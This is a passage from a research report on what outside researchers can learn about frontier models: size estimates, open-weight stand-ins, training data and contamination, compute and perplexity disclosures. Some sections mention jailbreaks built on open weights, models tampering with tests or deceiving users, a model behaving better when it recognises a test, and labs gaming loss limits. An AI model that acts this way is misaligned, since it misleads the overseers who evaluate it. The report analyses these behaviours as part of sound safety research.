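| GPT-4.1 | 111 billion | 2.2 trillion | 0.7–6.9 trillion |

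The figures are compatible only because they are so imprecise. Li's range for GPT-4.1 runs from 677 billion parameters to ten times that. The two methods disagree about which OpenAI model knows more. Li's scores put GPT-4.1 well ahead of GPT-5.4, while Nikolić's put it slightly behind. Several of Nikolić's bounds stop at 405 billion because the largest open model in the comparison group is that size. Nikolić also had to leave out models whose reasoning can't be switched off, including Gemini Pro and OpenAI's o-series. Such estimates can show that a model is very large, but they are too rough to show whether a fault gets worse with size.

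Li's questions may be more useful for telling whether a new version of a model is a new model or an update of the old one. Two models that share most of their weights often give the same wrong answer to an obscure question, and unrelated models almost never do. By this test, Claude Opus 4.1 was an update of Opus 4, which matches Anthropic's own description. Each step from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4 looked more like a fresh training run, or at least a heavily changed base. If so, a researcher who found a fault in GPT-5.1 had little reason to assume that GPT-5.2 shared it. The evidence is thin, since some of these comparisons rest on about ten questions, and outsiders can't confirm the results for closed models.

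### Open-weight models as stand-ins

An open-weight model used in place of a closed one should work in a similar way. It should also be about as capable, because some dangers appear only in capable models.

Open models are fairly close to closed ones in capability. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the gap as the time since a publicly available closed model first matched the best open one. On 3 December 2026, the gap was 93 days for the Chinese company Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro and 177 days for Amazon's Ergo, the leading American open model. Kimi was 64 days behind when its weights came out a month earlier, and the gap grows until someone releases a better open model.

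Other measures give longer gaps. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, finds an average lag of four months since January 2026 on its general index. Mozilla calculates a lag of 4.4 months from METR's data on the length of tasks that models can complete. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts the lag in hacking skills at six to seven months. An undated analysis of 17 benchmarks, *How far behind are open models?*, found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. Developers of open models may tune them more closely to the public tests, in which case the usual figures understate the gap.

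A researcher studying AI hacking with open models is therefore working with roughly the abilities that frontier models had half a year ago. The gap may be wider because, as Raschka notes, labs may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models. Open models also cost a lot to study. Moonshot's earlier Kimi K2.5 has a trillion parameters, so at one byte each the weights alone fill about a terabyte of memory. Groups without that hardware can pay someone else to host the model, but then they can't inspect the weights and may not even be using the right ones. Li cites a study by Gao and colleagues that compared 31 hosted versions of Meta's Llama models with the originals and found that 11 gave measurably different answers.

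#### Which findings carry over

Anyone can check whether a finding about an open model's behaviour also holds for a closed model by trying the same prompts on it. Casper and colleagues report that researchers developed some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 by using an open model's weights to construct prompts that also worked on the closed models. Carlini and colleagues' attack carried over too. They first recovered the width almost exactly for five of six open models, then correctly for all five OpenAI models. The attack worked because nearly all language models end in the same kind of layer.

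Outside researchers can't check on their own whether a finding about the inside of an open model also holds for a closed one. Google DeepMind has released the weights of its small Gemma models along with sparse autoencoders, which are tools for breaking a model's activations down into recognisable features. An outsider might use them to find the signal that Gemma uses to recognise a test, but can't look for the same signal in Gemini or Claude Fable 5.2. Nobody outside the lab will learn whether the finding holds there unless the lab runs the experiment and publishes it, or gives the researcher access to the model. Many results from open models have been neither confirmed nor refuted for the models that people use most.

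There are good reasons to expect some of them to fail. In a dense model, every weight takes part in producing every token. Many large models use a design called mixture of experts, in which each token passes through only a few of many specialised blocks, so most of the weights are unused for any given token. Nikolić's method of estimating a model's size worked well on dense open models but less well on models with experts. When Nikolić held out each of the 19 dense models in turn and predicted its size from the others, every prediction was within a factor of two. On 16 open models with experts, the unadjusted estimates ranged from a fifth of the true size to 1.7 times it. Halving these estimates and adding direct comparisons with dense models gave lower bounds that all held, but they ranged from 11% to 86% of the true size. Nikolić found no correction that would turn the bounds into size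 estimates.

Interpretability findings could also fail to transfer between architectures. A researcher who finds a behaviour in one part of a dense model, and switches it off there, may find the same behaviour spread across several experts in a mixture-of-experts model, where only some experts are active for a given prompt.

Later training can distort estimates of a model's size without changing the size itself. Li's method estimated that Nvidia's Nemotron, a 70-billion-parameter model, had about 490 billion parameters, an error Li attributes to heavy post-training. It estimated that Meta's Llama 4 Scout, which has 109 billion parameters, had about 18 billion, apparently because that model refuses so often.

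An outsider who wants a stand-in for a closed model therefore needs to know at least whether the closed model is dense or a mixture of experts, and roughly how large it is. Outsiders know neither fact about the leading closed models, so Nikolić had to treat each one as a possible mixture of experts. A lab could disclose both facts in one line of a system card.

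## Training data

A model's weights don't show what its developer trained it on. Most developers of open-weight models keep their training data private, as the leading labs do, so a researcher who can inspect every layer of a downloaded model may still be unable to tell where one of its behaviors came from.

### Four kinds of data

Pre-training text is by far the largest kind. Human feedback consists of answers people write for the model to imitate and their choices between the model's own answers. Reinforcement-learning tasks are problems whose answers are checked automatically. Synthetic data is text that another model generates. These kinds overlap. For example, a lab may have one model write several answers, ask people to choose the best, and train a second model on their choices.

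| Kind of data | Safety questions it could answer | What an outsider would need |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training text | Did test questions leak into training? Which documents taught the model a dangerous skill? Did the lab remove harmful material? | A searchable copy of the text, or at least the filter's rules and the share it removed |
| Human feedback | Did people reward answers that sounded right over answers that were right? | The instructions to the people, and a sample of their choices |
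| Reinforcement-learning tasks | Could the model earn a reward by cheating or by hiding what it did? | The tasks and the code that scores them |
| Synthetic data | Did the model pick up another model's faults, or test questions that the other model had memorised? | The name of the other model, and what the lab asked it to write |

The leading labs publish almost no details of their training data. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, which records the answers behind OpenAI's 2025 index score, shows that the company earned its only point for training data by naming its web crawler and explaining how websites can block it. OpenAI disclosed nothing about its instructions to the people who write or rate answers, or about the purpose of its synthetic data. On filtering, it referred to "rigorous filtering to maintain data quality and mitigate potential risks", for which the scorers gave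 no credit. Their example of a good answer lists each step, including the removal of abuse images and of text that overlaps with tests. The public summaries that European and Californian law now require don't go into this much detail either, and the risk of copyright claims gives labs another reason to say little.

### Leaked test questions

Researchers call a test contaminated when its questions or answers have found their way into a model's training data. Suppose a model scores 67% on a test, and suppose it solves 95% of any questions that leaked. A researcher wants to know how well it does on questions it has never seen. If L is the leaked share and u is the score on unseen questions, the published score is a weighted average of the two:

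0.95 × L + u × (1 − L) = 0.67, so u = (0.67 − 0.95 × L) / (1 − L)

| Share of questions that leaked | Score on unseen questions |
|---|---|
| 0% | 67% |
| 20% | 60% |
| 40% | 48% |
| 60% | 25% |

If the test offers four options per question, the model in the last row does no better than guessing on questions it hasn't seen. Its published score is 67%, the same as a model that had seen none of the questions. Without the training data, an outsider doesn't know which row applies, and the 95% figure is also a guess. A researcher who had the data could score the leaked and clean questions separately, as OpenAI did for GPT-3.

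Contamination, in which test answers leak into the training data, can mislead safety researchers. It makes a model look more dangerous than it is on a test of hacking skill and, more worryingly, safer than it is on a test of honesty or of willingness to refuse harmful requests.

#### SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified was for a time the standard test of AI coding. It has 500 problems taken from public Python projects. The model receives a description of a bug and the code before the fix, and it passes if its own fix satisfies tests that it can't see. OpenAI created the benchmark in 2024 by having engineers review 1,699 problems from an older version and discard the faulty ones. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, February 2026) says that the company has stopped reporting scores on it and advises other developers to do the same.

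OpenAI first became suspicious when GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible. One of them, from the web framework Django, required a new parameter named "edit_only", which the problem description didn't explicitly ask for. In its reasoning trace, the model recalled that Django had added such a parameter around version 4.1. Someone who couldn't read the trace would have seen only a correct solution.

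The benchmark also had faults. OpenAI had at least six engineers examine each of 138 problems that its o3 model couldn't reliably solve, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of the problems. Some tests rejected working solutions over details such as a function's name, and others checked for features that weren't in the problem description.

The flawed problems number about 82, or 16% of the benchmark. A model that solved all the others and none of these would score 84%, and the best published score was already 80.9%. Near that ceiling, a model gains by having memorized what the faulty tests require, and OpenAI found evidence that models trained on a problem were more likely to pass it. OpenAI concluded that rising scores increasingly reflected exposure to the benchmark. But it didn't estimate how many of the 500 problems were in any model's training data, so nobody can correct the old scores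 with the formula above.

This mattered for safety as well as marketing, because OpenAI uses its measurements of coding ability when it assesses severe risks. The company recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, in which it had found fewer and milder leaks. It later estimated that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks were broken as well.

### What outputs reveal about the data

To see how far the leak had spread, OpenAI used a method that doesn't require access to anyone's training data. It gave GPT-5 the description, the official fix and the hidden tests for each problem, and had it question three other models for up to 15 turns, trying different prompts to get them to recite details. One judge model rated how much each answer revealed. For the worst cases, another judge checked that GPT-5 hadn't supplied the answer, and people reviewed the examples that OpenAI published.

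All three models had been trained on some of the problems. GPT-5.2 reproduced an exact fix after reading a fragment of the description. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word. Google's Gemini 3 Flash described the bug and the fix, including the line numbers, from only a problem's identification number.

An independent researcher could run the same kind of probe through ordinary APIs. If a model recites a text verbatim, that is strong evidence that the text was in its training data, but a failure to recite it is much weaker evidence that it wasn't. OpenAI points out that students who have seen an exam in advance do better even if they haven't memorised the answers. The probe can therefore find some leaks, but it can't measure the share that leaked, which the calculation needs. It also can't show whether a lab trained on the benchmark itself or only on the public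 projects that the benchmark's problems came from.

The larger limitation is that the researcher must already have the text. GPT-5, for example, was checking for a known fix. Researchers can't use this method to list the contents of a training set or to find a harmful document they didn't know to look for.

Membership inference, a more statistical approach, has a similar limitation. A model tends to assign higher probability to text it was trained on, so the researcher compares the probability of a suspect passage with that of similar passages that can't have been in the training data. This requires an API that returns probabilities. It also requires a fair comparison, which is hard to find without knowing the training data, and a model will assign high probability to a passage full of stock phrases even if it wasn't trained on that passage.

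Researchers can avoid some of these difficulties by writing new questions and keeping them private, as OpenAI now recommends. This can give an uncontaminated score, but it is expensive, and other outsiders can't inspect a private test for the kind of faults that OpenAI's engineers found. Private tests also measure how well a model performs, so they don't help researchers who want to know what harmful material is in the training data.

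### Abuse images in LAION-5B

In 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory searched LAION-5B, a public training set, for images of child sexual abuse. The nonprofit LAION compiled the dataset from a crawl of the web. It contains about 5.8 billion links to images, with captions and some automatic ratings, and developers used parts of it to train the image generator Stable Diffusion. People had suspected for years that the dataset contained illegal images, but nobody had measured how many.

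*Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023) used several kinds of automatic matching. Thiel explained the steps in an interview for *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data* (Hendrix, 2023). Thiel began with the images that LAION had rated most likely to be explicit, and sent their links to PhotoDNA, a Microsoft service that compares an image's fingerprint with those of known abuse images. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection checked the matches. Thiel then used the dataset's numerical descriptions of the confirmed images to find hundreds of thousands of others with similar content, and tested those too. A separate classifier searched for abuse images not yet in any database. The researchers did not view the images.

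The study found 3,226 suspected abuse images, and outside experts confirmed 1,008 of them, according to 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse*. About 30% of the links that Thiel checked were already dead, so models trained earlier may have learned from more such images. Thiel guessed that the true number was two to five times what the study found.

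LAION withdrew the dataset at once. LAION (2024) then compared it with 16.2 million fingerprints of images and links from child-protection organisations, along with a list from Thiel, and removed 2,236 matching links. It argued that this figure refuted estimates of many thousands. The comparison doesn't support that conclusion, because it relied mostly on exact fingerprints of images the organisations already knew about, and any change to an image stops its fingerprint from matching. However, Thiel's multiple was only a guess, and the two counts are of the same order of magnitude. Thiel and LAION could argue over the number because both could examine the same data.

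If LAION had deleted only the entries for illegal images from its public dataset, anyone could have identified those entries by comparing the old version with the new one. LAION therefore deleted about 65 million entries in all, most of them harmless.

Thiel told Hendrix that the LAION-5B study was possible only because the training material was open. He expected closed models to have the same problem to varying degrees. Some people concluded that open datasets are dangerous, and LAION-5B did give the links to anyone who downloaded it.

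#### A closed dataset

Amazon's experience in 2025 shows what happens when only the company can inspect its training data. Amazon scanned data it had collected to train its models, removed whatever its software flagged, and sent about 1.1 million reports of suspected child sexual abuse material to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the American clearing house for such reports. Officials there said they could do nothing with the reports because Amazon had given almost no information about where the images came from (The Star, *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material*, 2026). Amazon said that it didn't have those details, and that it had set its scanner to flag too much rather than too little.

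After people reviewed the images, Amazon announced that 99.6% of the reports had been false alarms. It withdrew those reports, confirmed 4,376 images and gave the center the web addresses of the confirmed images. Nobody without access to the data could have corrected the original count.

### Where a dangerous skill comes from

Thiel's study showed that the images were in the dataset but not how they affected the models. Thiel thought they probably had some influence, but noted that a model might produce such material anyway by combining things it had learned separately. To measure the effect of a set of documents, researchers have to train the same model with and without them.

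In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) did this with knowledge related to biological weapons. They trained a series of 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens of public text. One model was trained on all of it. For the others, they first removed documents on risky biology. A program flagged every document that contained at least two words from a list, such as "pathogen". In one version of the filter, a small classifier then checked the flagged documents from the final phase of training and restored those it classified as harmless. The strictest version removed everything flagged, which was 8.42% of the documents in the main phase of training and 9.36% in the final phase. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

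The researchers tested the models with WMDP-Bio, a set of harmless multiple-choice questions on subjects close to dangerous ones. Always picking the longest answer scored 46%, so they discarded questions that other models could guess from the options alone. They also made a harder version in which the model never sees the options side by side. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version. Their scores on unrelated subjects did not noticeably fall.

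They then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text. The filtered models substantially resisted this for 10,000 steps, more than ten times as long as models protected by the best existing methods, which developers apply after pre-training. Even fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles weakened those later protections, while the filtered models still lacked the knowledge.

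The models differed in little besides their data, so the experiment shows fairly directly that the knowledge came from a small part of the training text.

The protection has limits. A filtered model can still answer a question if someone puts a relevant scientific abstract in the prompt. None of the defences the team tried withstood fine-tuning combined with supplied text. The models were also small, and the questions are only a proxy for the skills a weapon-maker would need. An attacker with good data could train for longer, although O'Brien and colleagues think such data would be expensive to assemble.

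Filtering may backfire for other kinds of harm. Two other teams removed toxic text from pre-training data and found that the models were sometimes easier to trick into bad behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a model needs particular documents to learn precise facts, but can be rude or go along with a harmful request without having seen particular documents. If they are right, outsiders learn little from a lab's statement that it removed "harmful content" unless the lab specifies what kind.

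Several frontier developers have said that they filter their pre-training data. According to O'Brien and colleagues, none has given precise details of what it removed, how much it removed, what method it used, or how it judged the result. An outsider therefore can't tell whether a closed model's poor score on a biology test comes from ignorance, which would probably survive an attack, or from training to refuse, which might not. Labs could describe their filters without publishing the dangerous documents. O'Brien and colleagues released their models and code but withheld their dataset of filtered text as a precaution.

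### Rewards and fully open models

A lab's rewards are even harder to study from outside than its training text. If a coding model can pass its tests by tampering with them and is rewarded only for passing, training will strengthen the tampering, just as it will strengthen bluffing if raters prefer a confident mistake to an honest "I don't know". A researcher who catches a finished model deceiving a user can't tell from its outputs whether the rewards taught it to do so. Apollo Research has reviewed training incentives with a lab's cooperation, but an independent researcher needs a model whose developer publishes the tasks and rewards.

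Developers call a model fully open when they release the data and code behind it as well as the weights. The best-known examples are the Olmo models from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit in Seattle. For Olmo 3, Ai2 released the training data for every stage, including the tasks used in reinforcement learning, along with checkpoints, logs and the tools for finding test questions in the data (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025, *Olmo 3*). The largest version has 32 billion parameters and performs roughly as well as Alibaba's open-weight Qwen 3 of the same size.

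Researchers can search Olmo's training data for test questions and measure directly what share of them leaked into it. Such leaks can distort research on rewards as well as test scores. Much of that research had used open-weight models with undisclosed data, and in some of it, rewards unrelated to the right answer improved a model's scores as much as correct rewards did. Ettinger and colleagues cite evidence that the models' earlier training data included the test questions. The models may have been reproducing memorized answers, in which case the experiments showed little about rewards. Ai2 therefore released a version of Olmo for such experiments and removed anything that overlapped with the earlier data from its reinforcement-learning tasks.

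Outside groups have begun to trace particular behaviours to training data. Ai2 reported in September 2026 that Goodfire, an interpretability company, had used Olmo's preference data, which consists of pairs of better and worse answers, to find the individual examples behind an unwanted behaviour. Goodfire then tested fixes that kept the benefits of the rest of the training. Ai2's *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack* describes similar work on social reasoning, where the most influential text was writing rich in dialogue about people's relationships. An outsider could have observed either behaviour in a closed model but could not have traced it to the data.

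The main drawback of fully open models is that they are small. Olmo 3 has 32 billion parameters, while the largest open-weight models have a trillion. Ettinger and colleagues estimate that the computing time for the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model cost about $2.75 million, so a nonprofit can afford a model of this size but not easily one at the frontier. Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro*, released in November 2026, presents a suite of even smaller models, with 275 million to 2.7 billion parameters, that researchers can study on modest hardware.

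*Introducing Olmo-core 3* (Wiggers, 2026) describes open software designed to train models of up to about a trillion parameters. Ai2 is using it for the next generation of Olmo. A fully open model of that size would let outside researchers test whether their findings hold at a larger scale, though still only with Ai2's data and rewards.

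## Training compute

Training compute is the number of operations used to train a model. A lab could disclose it in a single line, whereas disclosing its training data would mean publishing trillions of words. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) that labs usually keep their training compute secret for competitive reasons.

### What the number is for

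Risk researchers use training compute to forecast what models will be able to do. More compute generally produces a model that predicts text better, and the relationship is regular enough that OpenAI forecast GPT-4's error rate from much smaller runs. An outsider who knew the compute behind several generations of a lab's models could extend the curve to the next one. Predicting which dangerous skills will accompany a lower error rate is much harder. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, as saying that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear where on one such curve.

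Researchers also want to know how much progress comes from more compute and how much from better methods. Epoch AI estimates this statistically by combining the trend in its capabilities index with data on training compute. Governments can count chips and watch data centres, but they can't easily stop a method from spreading. If most progress comes from methods, a much smaller developer may soon be able to train an equally dangerous model.

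Some laws also use training compute to decide which models they cover. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a systemic risk, and it puts extra duties on the model's developer. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act set the threshold at 10²⁶. An outsider who doesn't know a model's training compute may be unable to tell whether its developer is breaking one of these laws or is exempt from it.

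### Estimating compute from outside

The usual estimate is the calculation that OpenAI published for GPT-3, written as a formula:

C = 6ND

C is training compute, N is the number of active parameters and D is the number of training tokens. In a mixture-of-experts model, N includes only the parameters used to process each token.

Suppose an outsider estimates that a closed model has between 100 and 400 billion active parameters and that the lab trained it on between 15 and 60 trillion tokens.

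| Active parameters (N) | Training tokens (D) | Compute (6ND) | Above the EU's 10²⁵? | Above California's 10²⁶? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 billion | 15 trillion | 9 × 10²⁴ | No | No |
| 100 billion | 60 trillion | 3.6 × 10²⁵ | Yes | No |
| 400 billion | 15 trillion | 3.6 × 10²⁵ | Yes | No |
| 400 billion | 60 trillion | 1.4 × 10²⁶ | Yes | Yes |

Each guess spans a factor of four, so the compute estimate spans a factor of sixteen. The model could therefore fall below both thresholds or above both. The real uncertainty can easily be larger. Li's 90% ranges for the size of closed models spanned a factor of ten, and they covered total rather than active parameters.

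Epoch AI and other outsiders can also estimate compute from hardware, by multiplying the number of chips, the operations each chip can perform per second, the share of that speed the lab achieves in practice, and the length of the run in seconds. An Nvidia H100 chip performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic. If a lab runs 25,000 of them for 90 days at 40% of full speed, the total is

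25,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.8 million seconds = 7.8 × 10²⁵

News reports and satellite images may show roughly how many chips a lab has, but not how many it used for a particular model. If a lab trained a model on 25,000 to 50,000 chips for 60 to 120 days at 30% to 50% of full speed, the training took between 3.9 × 10²⁵ and 2.6 × 10²⁶ operations. Labs can also train in 8-bit arithmetic, which roughly doubles the chips' speed and so the number of operations they perform in the same time.

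A third method works backwards from a model's test scores. It is circular for anyone who wants to study how ability depends on compute.

#### What counts as training

The formula covers only pre-training. In reinforcement learning, the model first writes many attempts at a task, which takes about two operations per active parameter for each token. The lab then trains on some of those attempts, which takes the usual six operations per active parameter for each token. Suppose a model with 200 billion active parameters was pre-trained on 30 trillion tokens, which took 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations. If it then wrote 40 trillion tokens of attempts and the lab trained on half of them, reinforcement learning would add 4 × 10²⁵ operations and more than double the total. Outsiders don't know how much the model wrote or how much of it the lab used. California's threshold includes this compute, so a model can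 exceed it after pre-training ends.

A definition of training compute has to specify whether it includes the operations used to generate synthetic data. If a model with a trillion active parameters writes 10 trillion tokens for another model to learn from, writing them takes 2 × 10²⁵ operations. Two estimates of the new model's training compute aren't comparable if only one includes those operations.

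Labs also spend compute on failed runs and on experiments that never become products. This compute doesn't go into the final model, but the lab may have learned from it how to build that model. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that labs regularly publish how they divide all their compute and that an independent auditor verify the figures. Its example disclosure assigns 64% to research on making models more capable and 19% to serving customers. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) suggests that outsiders could begin estimating this division from public sources. Anthropic has started to report its own division in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*.

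### When a lab revealed a limit

Outsiders can rarely test their estimates of a frontier model's training compute. They could partly do so on 4 December 2026, when Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, announced that most of the Claude models released that year had taken fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and some considerably fewer. These included models that had advanced the frontier. McCandlish said people generally overestimated Anthropic's training compute.

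Vladimir Nesov, who writes about compute on LessWrong, had guessed that the Claude Opus 4.x models took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train. Nesov revised the guess in a reply to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*. The table shows Nesov's assumptions and the compute the formula gives for them.

| | Earlier guess | Revised guess |
|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | 650 billion | 450 billion |
| Training tokens per active parameter | 120 | 60 |
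| Training tokens | 78 trillion | 27 trillion |
| Compute (6ND) | 3.0 × 10²⁶ | 7.3 × 10²⁵ |

If McCandlish's statement covers these models, Nesov's first guess was at least three times too high. Nesov had derived it partly from Anthropic's prices and probable profit on them, and had to change several assumptions at once to fit the new limit. Because Nesov chose the revised guess to fit that limit, the limit doesn't confirm it.

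McCandlish gave only an upper limit and didn't say which models it covered. Nesov thinks it probably covers some versions of Opus 4, and that the larger Mythos and Fable models may have used more compute. backslashN notes Anthropic's later clarification that the limit includes reinforcement learning.

#### Does compute still indicate danger?

backslashN considers the announcement very bad news for proposed international agreements that would control AI by monitoring large computing clusters. If a frontier model takes less compute than people thought, a smaller cluster could train one in secret. Nesov's answer is that it depends on how much compute the more dangerous abilities require. Suppose Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10²⁶ operations, and methods developed since then make training three times as efficient. Another developer would still need 10²⁶ to match it. Both figures are guesses, and Anthropic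 could replace the first with a fact.

The announcement also weakens the case for a legal threshold of 10²⁶. According to IT之家, McCandlish said that such a threshold could miss capable models and had left the Hugging Face hack outside the rules. Anthropic had supported 10²⁶ as a starting point in California but has recommended 10²⁵ for large developers since June 2026. McCandlish expected the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently.

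Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, argues that improvements in algorithms now matter so much that a developer might stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10²⁶ operations in one training run. Kaplan still regards compute as perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because labs need it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. The Chinese outlet 机器之心 reports both views in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). If Kaplan is right, a model's training compute is a poorer guide to its danger, but outside researchers still need the figure to check the claim about algorithms.

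### The perplexity figures

In late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic began publishing how well their models predicted text after pre-training, a measurement they had long kept private. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), disclosed the results for successive OpenAI models on 22 November in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Pachocki acknowledged that this would help competitors but judged shared safety measures more urgent. Kaplan (2026) responded on 4 December with Anthropic's figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*.

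A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. To measure its loss, a lab runs it on text it hasn't trained on and averages the negative logarithms of the probabilities the model gave to the tokens that actually came next. A lower loss is better. Perplexity expresses the same result as e raised to the power of the loss, if the logarithms are natural. GPT-3.5's loss of 0.99 is a perplexity of 2.7, which means the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.7 equally likely tokens each time. GPT-6.2 Astra's loss of 0.761 is a perplexity of 2.1.

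The table combines figures from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) and 机器之心. The capability score is Anthropic's version of Epoch's capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks. Anthropic tested its own models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's models in their public configuration, so the scores somewhat favour Anthropic.

| Model | Loss | Capability score |
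|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI** | | |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | – |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | – |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Unreleased model, November 2026 | 0.732 | – |
| **Anthropic** | | |
| Claude 1 | 0.313 | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
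| Unreleased model, November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

#### What outsiders can infer

The figures show that both labs had better models than the ones they were selling. They also suggest that nearly all of OpenAI's improvement between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, came from post-training and the shift to reasoning models, since, as Mowshowitz observes, the loss barely changed in that period. Outsiders had no comparable evidence before these figures.

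*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to OpenAI's data for METR, leaving out the unreleased model. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast.

This could mean that AI had begun to speed up OpenAI's research, but gw (2026) offers a more ordinary explanation in *gw's Shortform*, arguing that OpenAI had failed to scale up pre-training for two years, then fixed the problem, applied two years of accumulated research at once and used compute it already had. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described a model from about March 2026 as the product of two years of research. gw doesn't claim this explanation is certainly right, only that others should have to beat it.

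If OpenAI disclosed the compute used to train each model, outsiders could plot loss against compute instead of against the date. New models on the old curve would mean that OpenAI had simply used more compute, while models well below it would mean that OpenAI had found better methods. The curve wouldn't show whether people or AI had found those methods. OpenAI published loss against compute for GPT-4, with compute given as a fraction of the total, but its new chart omits compute.

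Capability scores did not accelerate as sharply as the loss. On 5 December, METR suggested this may be because models differ in how much they gain from writing more tokens before they answer. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) notes that METR presented this as a hypothesis in a research note that had received less review than its usual reports.

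Outsiders also can't recalculate the losses, because OpenAI measured them on private text from its own codebase. Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI admitted the sample was small. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artifact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this, but mentions a related concern about tokenizers, the programs that cut text into tokens. OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Suppose the old one cut a passage into 1,000 tokens and the new one cuts it into 900. A total loss of 900 over the passage would be 0.9 per token with the old tokenizer and 1.0 with the new one, although the model was predicting the passage equally well. If OpenAI didn't correct for this, the flat part of its curve could hide some real progress.

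The labs used different text and different tokenizers, so Anthropic's 0.225 and OpenAI's 0.732 don't show that Anthropic has the better model. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think a third party could fairly easily create a shared dataset for testing every lab's models.

#### Kaplan's objections

Pachocki wants labs to use perplexity to set common limits, and to promise not to train past each limit until they can understand and monitor their models better. Perplexity reflects a wide range of abilities in one number, it doesn't reach a ceiling as benchmarks do, and a lab can measure it before reinforcement learning starts. Kaplan agrees that it is an excellent research tool but sees three problems with using it as a limit.

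Loss doesn't measure what a model learns from reinforcement learning. OpenAI's o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o on the capability index with almost the same loss. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. A loss limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but permitted o3, the more capable model.

Kaplan also fears that a limit on pre-training would push labs towards heavier reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous. Anthropic trains its models on thousands of reinforcement-learning tasks, and one badly designed reward can strengthen bad behaviour. As evidence, Kaplan compares four Claude models that went through the same post-training. On an automated audit in which a lower score means less misaligned behaviour, the smallest, Haiku 5.5, scored 3.19 and the largest, Fable 5.2, scored 2.67. This suggests that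 models with stronger pre-training learn good behaviour more readily. But Kaplan acknowledges that Fable 5.2 was also the most likely to recognise that it was being tested, so it may have behaved better only for that reason. Stronger pre-training can also make models harder to monitor. OpenAI found that as loss falls, models can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning. Kaplan replies that the models used as monitors will improve too.

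Labs could also game a measure based on loss. A developer that wanted to stay within a limit could change the last phase of pre-training, or use a different training objective, so that the loss looked worse but the finished product was just as good. Customers don't pay for low loss, so the developer would lose almost nothing by doing this. To score worse on a capability index, however, it would have to make its product worse or lie about the results.

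In an extreme example from Larsen and colleagues, a very capable model that never produces the letter Z would have infinite perplexity on ordinary text. They expect subtler versions of this trick, and suggest that auditors would have to read the lab's training algorithms and datasets to catch them. They still favour a limit, because they think auditors would probably notice the worst cheating and could then improve the rules. An independent researcher, who sees only the published loss, could not tell a weak model from a strong one that its developer had made to look weak.

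## Evaluation setups and reasoning traces

A test score depends on both the model and the evaluation setup, which consists of the prompts, tools, budget, grading and safeguards. Contracted evaluators know their own setups and can ask the lab about its model. An independent researcher trying to interpret a lab's safety test usually has only the system card.

### What a reader needs to know

The table lists the main details, with examples from OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) and from METR's evaluations of OpenAI's models. METR's main measure is the time horizon. A model with a two-hour time horizon succeeds about half the time at software tasks that take a skilled person two hours.

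| Detail | How leaving it out can mislead | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint | The lab may have tested a different version from the one it released, or a faulty one | OpenAI named a final checkpoint of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, then warned METR a day later that a bug might have affected it |
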